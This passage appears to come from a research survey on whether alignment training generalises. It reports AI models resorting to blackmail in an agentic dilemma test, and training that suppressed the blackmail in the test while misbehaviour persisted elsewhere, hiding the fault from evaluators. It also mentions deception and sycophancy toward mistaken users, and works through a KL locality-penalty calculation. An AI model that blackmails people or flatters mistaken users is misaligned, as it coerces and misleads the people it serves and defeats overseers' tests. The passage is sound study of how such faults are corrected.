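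Even the low rates after training on similar dilemmas were misleading, because separate automated audits of the model's conduct did not show the same improvement. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This kind of correction is risky because the fault remains but the test no longer reveals it.

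The advice data worked better, even though it was quite unlike the test: in these examples, a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on it matched the best test result with about 1/28 of the data, and the trained model also did better on the audits. The quality of the responses mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, misconduct rose to 19%.

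They also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. In further experiments, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the model still gave different answers when asked what it thought than when asked what Claude thought, which suggests that it had not fully adopted the character in the documents.

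In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on such documents, which discussed a specification of the intended behaviour, and then on examples of good conduct. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on the specification. A model may therefore not learn from examples alone how widely a correction applies.

Some corrections developed against particular tests also work beyond them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods for ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to improve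 several benchmarks at once while largely preserving general ability, which may have discouraged fixes that suited only one benchmark.

Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training still often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### Breadth against locality

In these results, training on narrow examples of good conduct sometimes improved behavior little beyond the test, whereas in emergent misalignment, training on narrow examples of bad conduct made models misbehave broadly. This may be because a model that already behaves well in most situations can fit the good examples by learning about one unusual situation. Examples of harmful advice contradict its usual conduct, so it may be easier to fit them with a broad change.

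A locality penalty can help in the first case and do harm in the second. It limits the spread of a change whether or not the spread is desirable. The operator's correction shows how this happens. Suppose 5% of the locality data are conversations with a mistaken user, and the original model agrees with 90% of those users. A successful correction lowers this to 10%. Counting only whether the model agrees, the KL divergence on each of these conversations is

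$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.76$$

Averaged over all the locality data, this is about 0.088. With $\lambda = 100$, the strength that Mitchell and colleagues used for most of their fine-tuning baselines, it adds 8.8 to the loss. Raising the probability of a proper correction on the edit example from 10% to 90% lowers the loss by only 2.2. Training would therefore favour a model that corrects the user in the edit example but keeps agreeing with mistaken users elsewhere.

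A weaker penalty would let the correction spread but protect other answers less. A better remedy is to remove the conversations with mistaken users from the locality data. The penalty could still protect factual answers, mathematics and agreement with users who are right. But someone has to recognise the edit scope in advance, which is the hard part of correcting conduct.

The operator could start from its table of offices and write two conversations for each office, one in which the user names the right holder and one in which the user insists on the wrong one. The first kind would test locality and the second generality. Some of the test conversations should concern subjects absent from the training data, such as tax deadlines or passport rules, because a model could learn to resist users' mistakes about ministers and still accept their mistakes about everything else.
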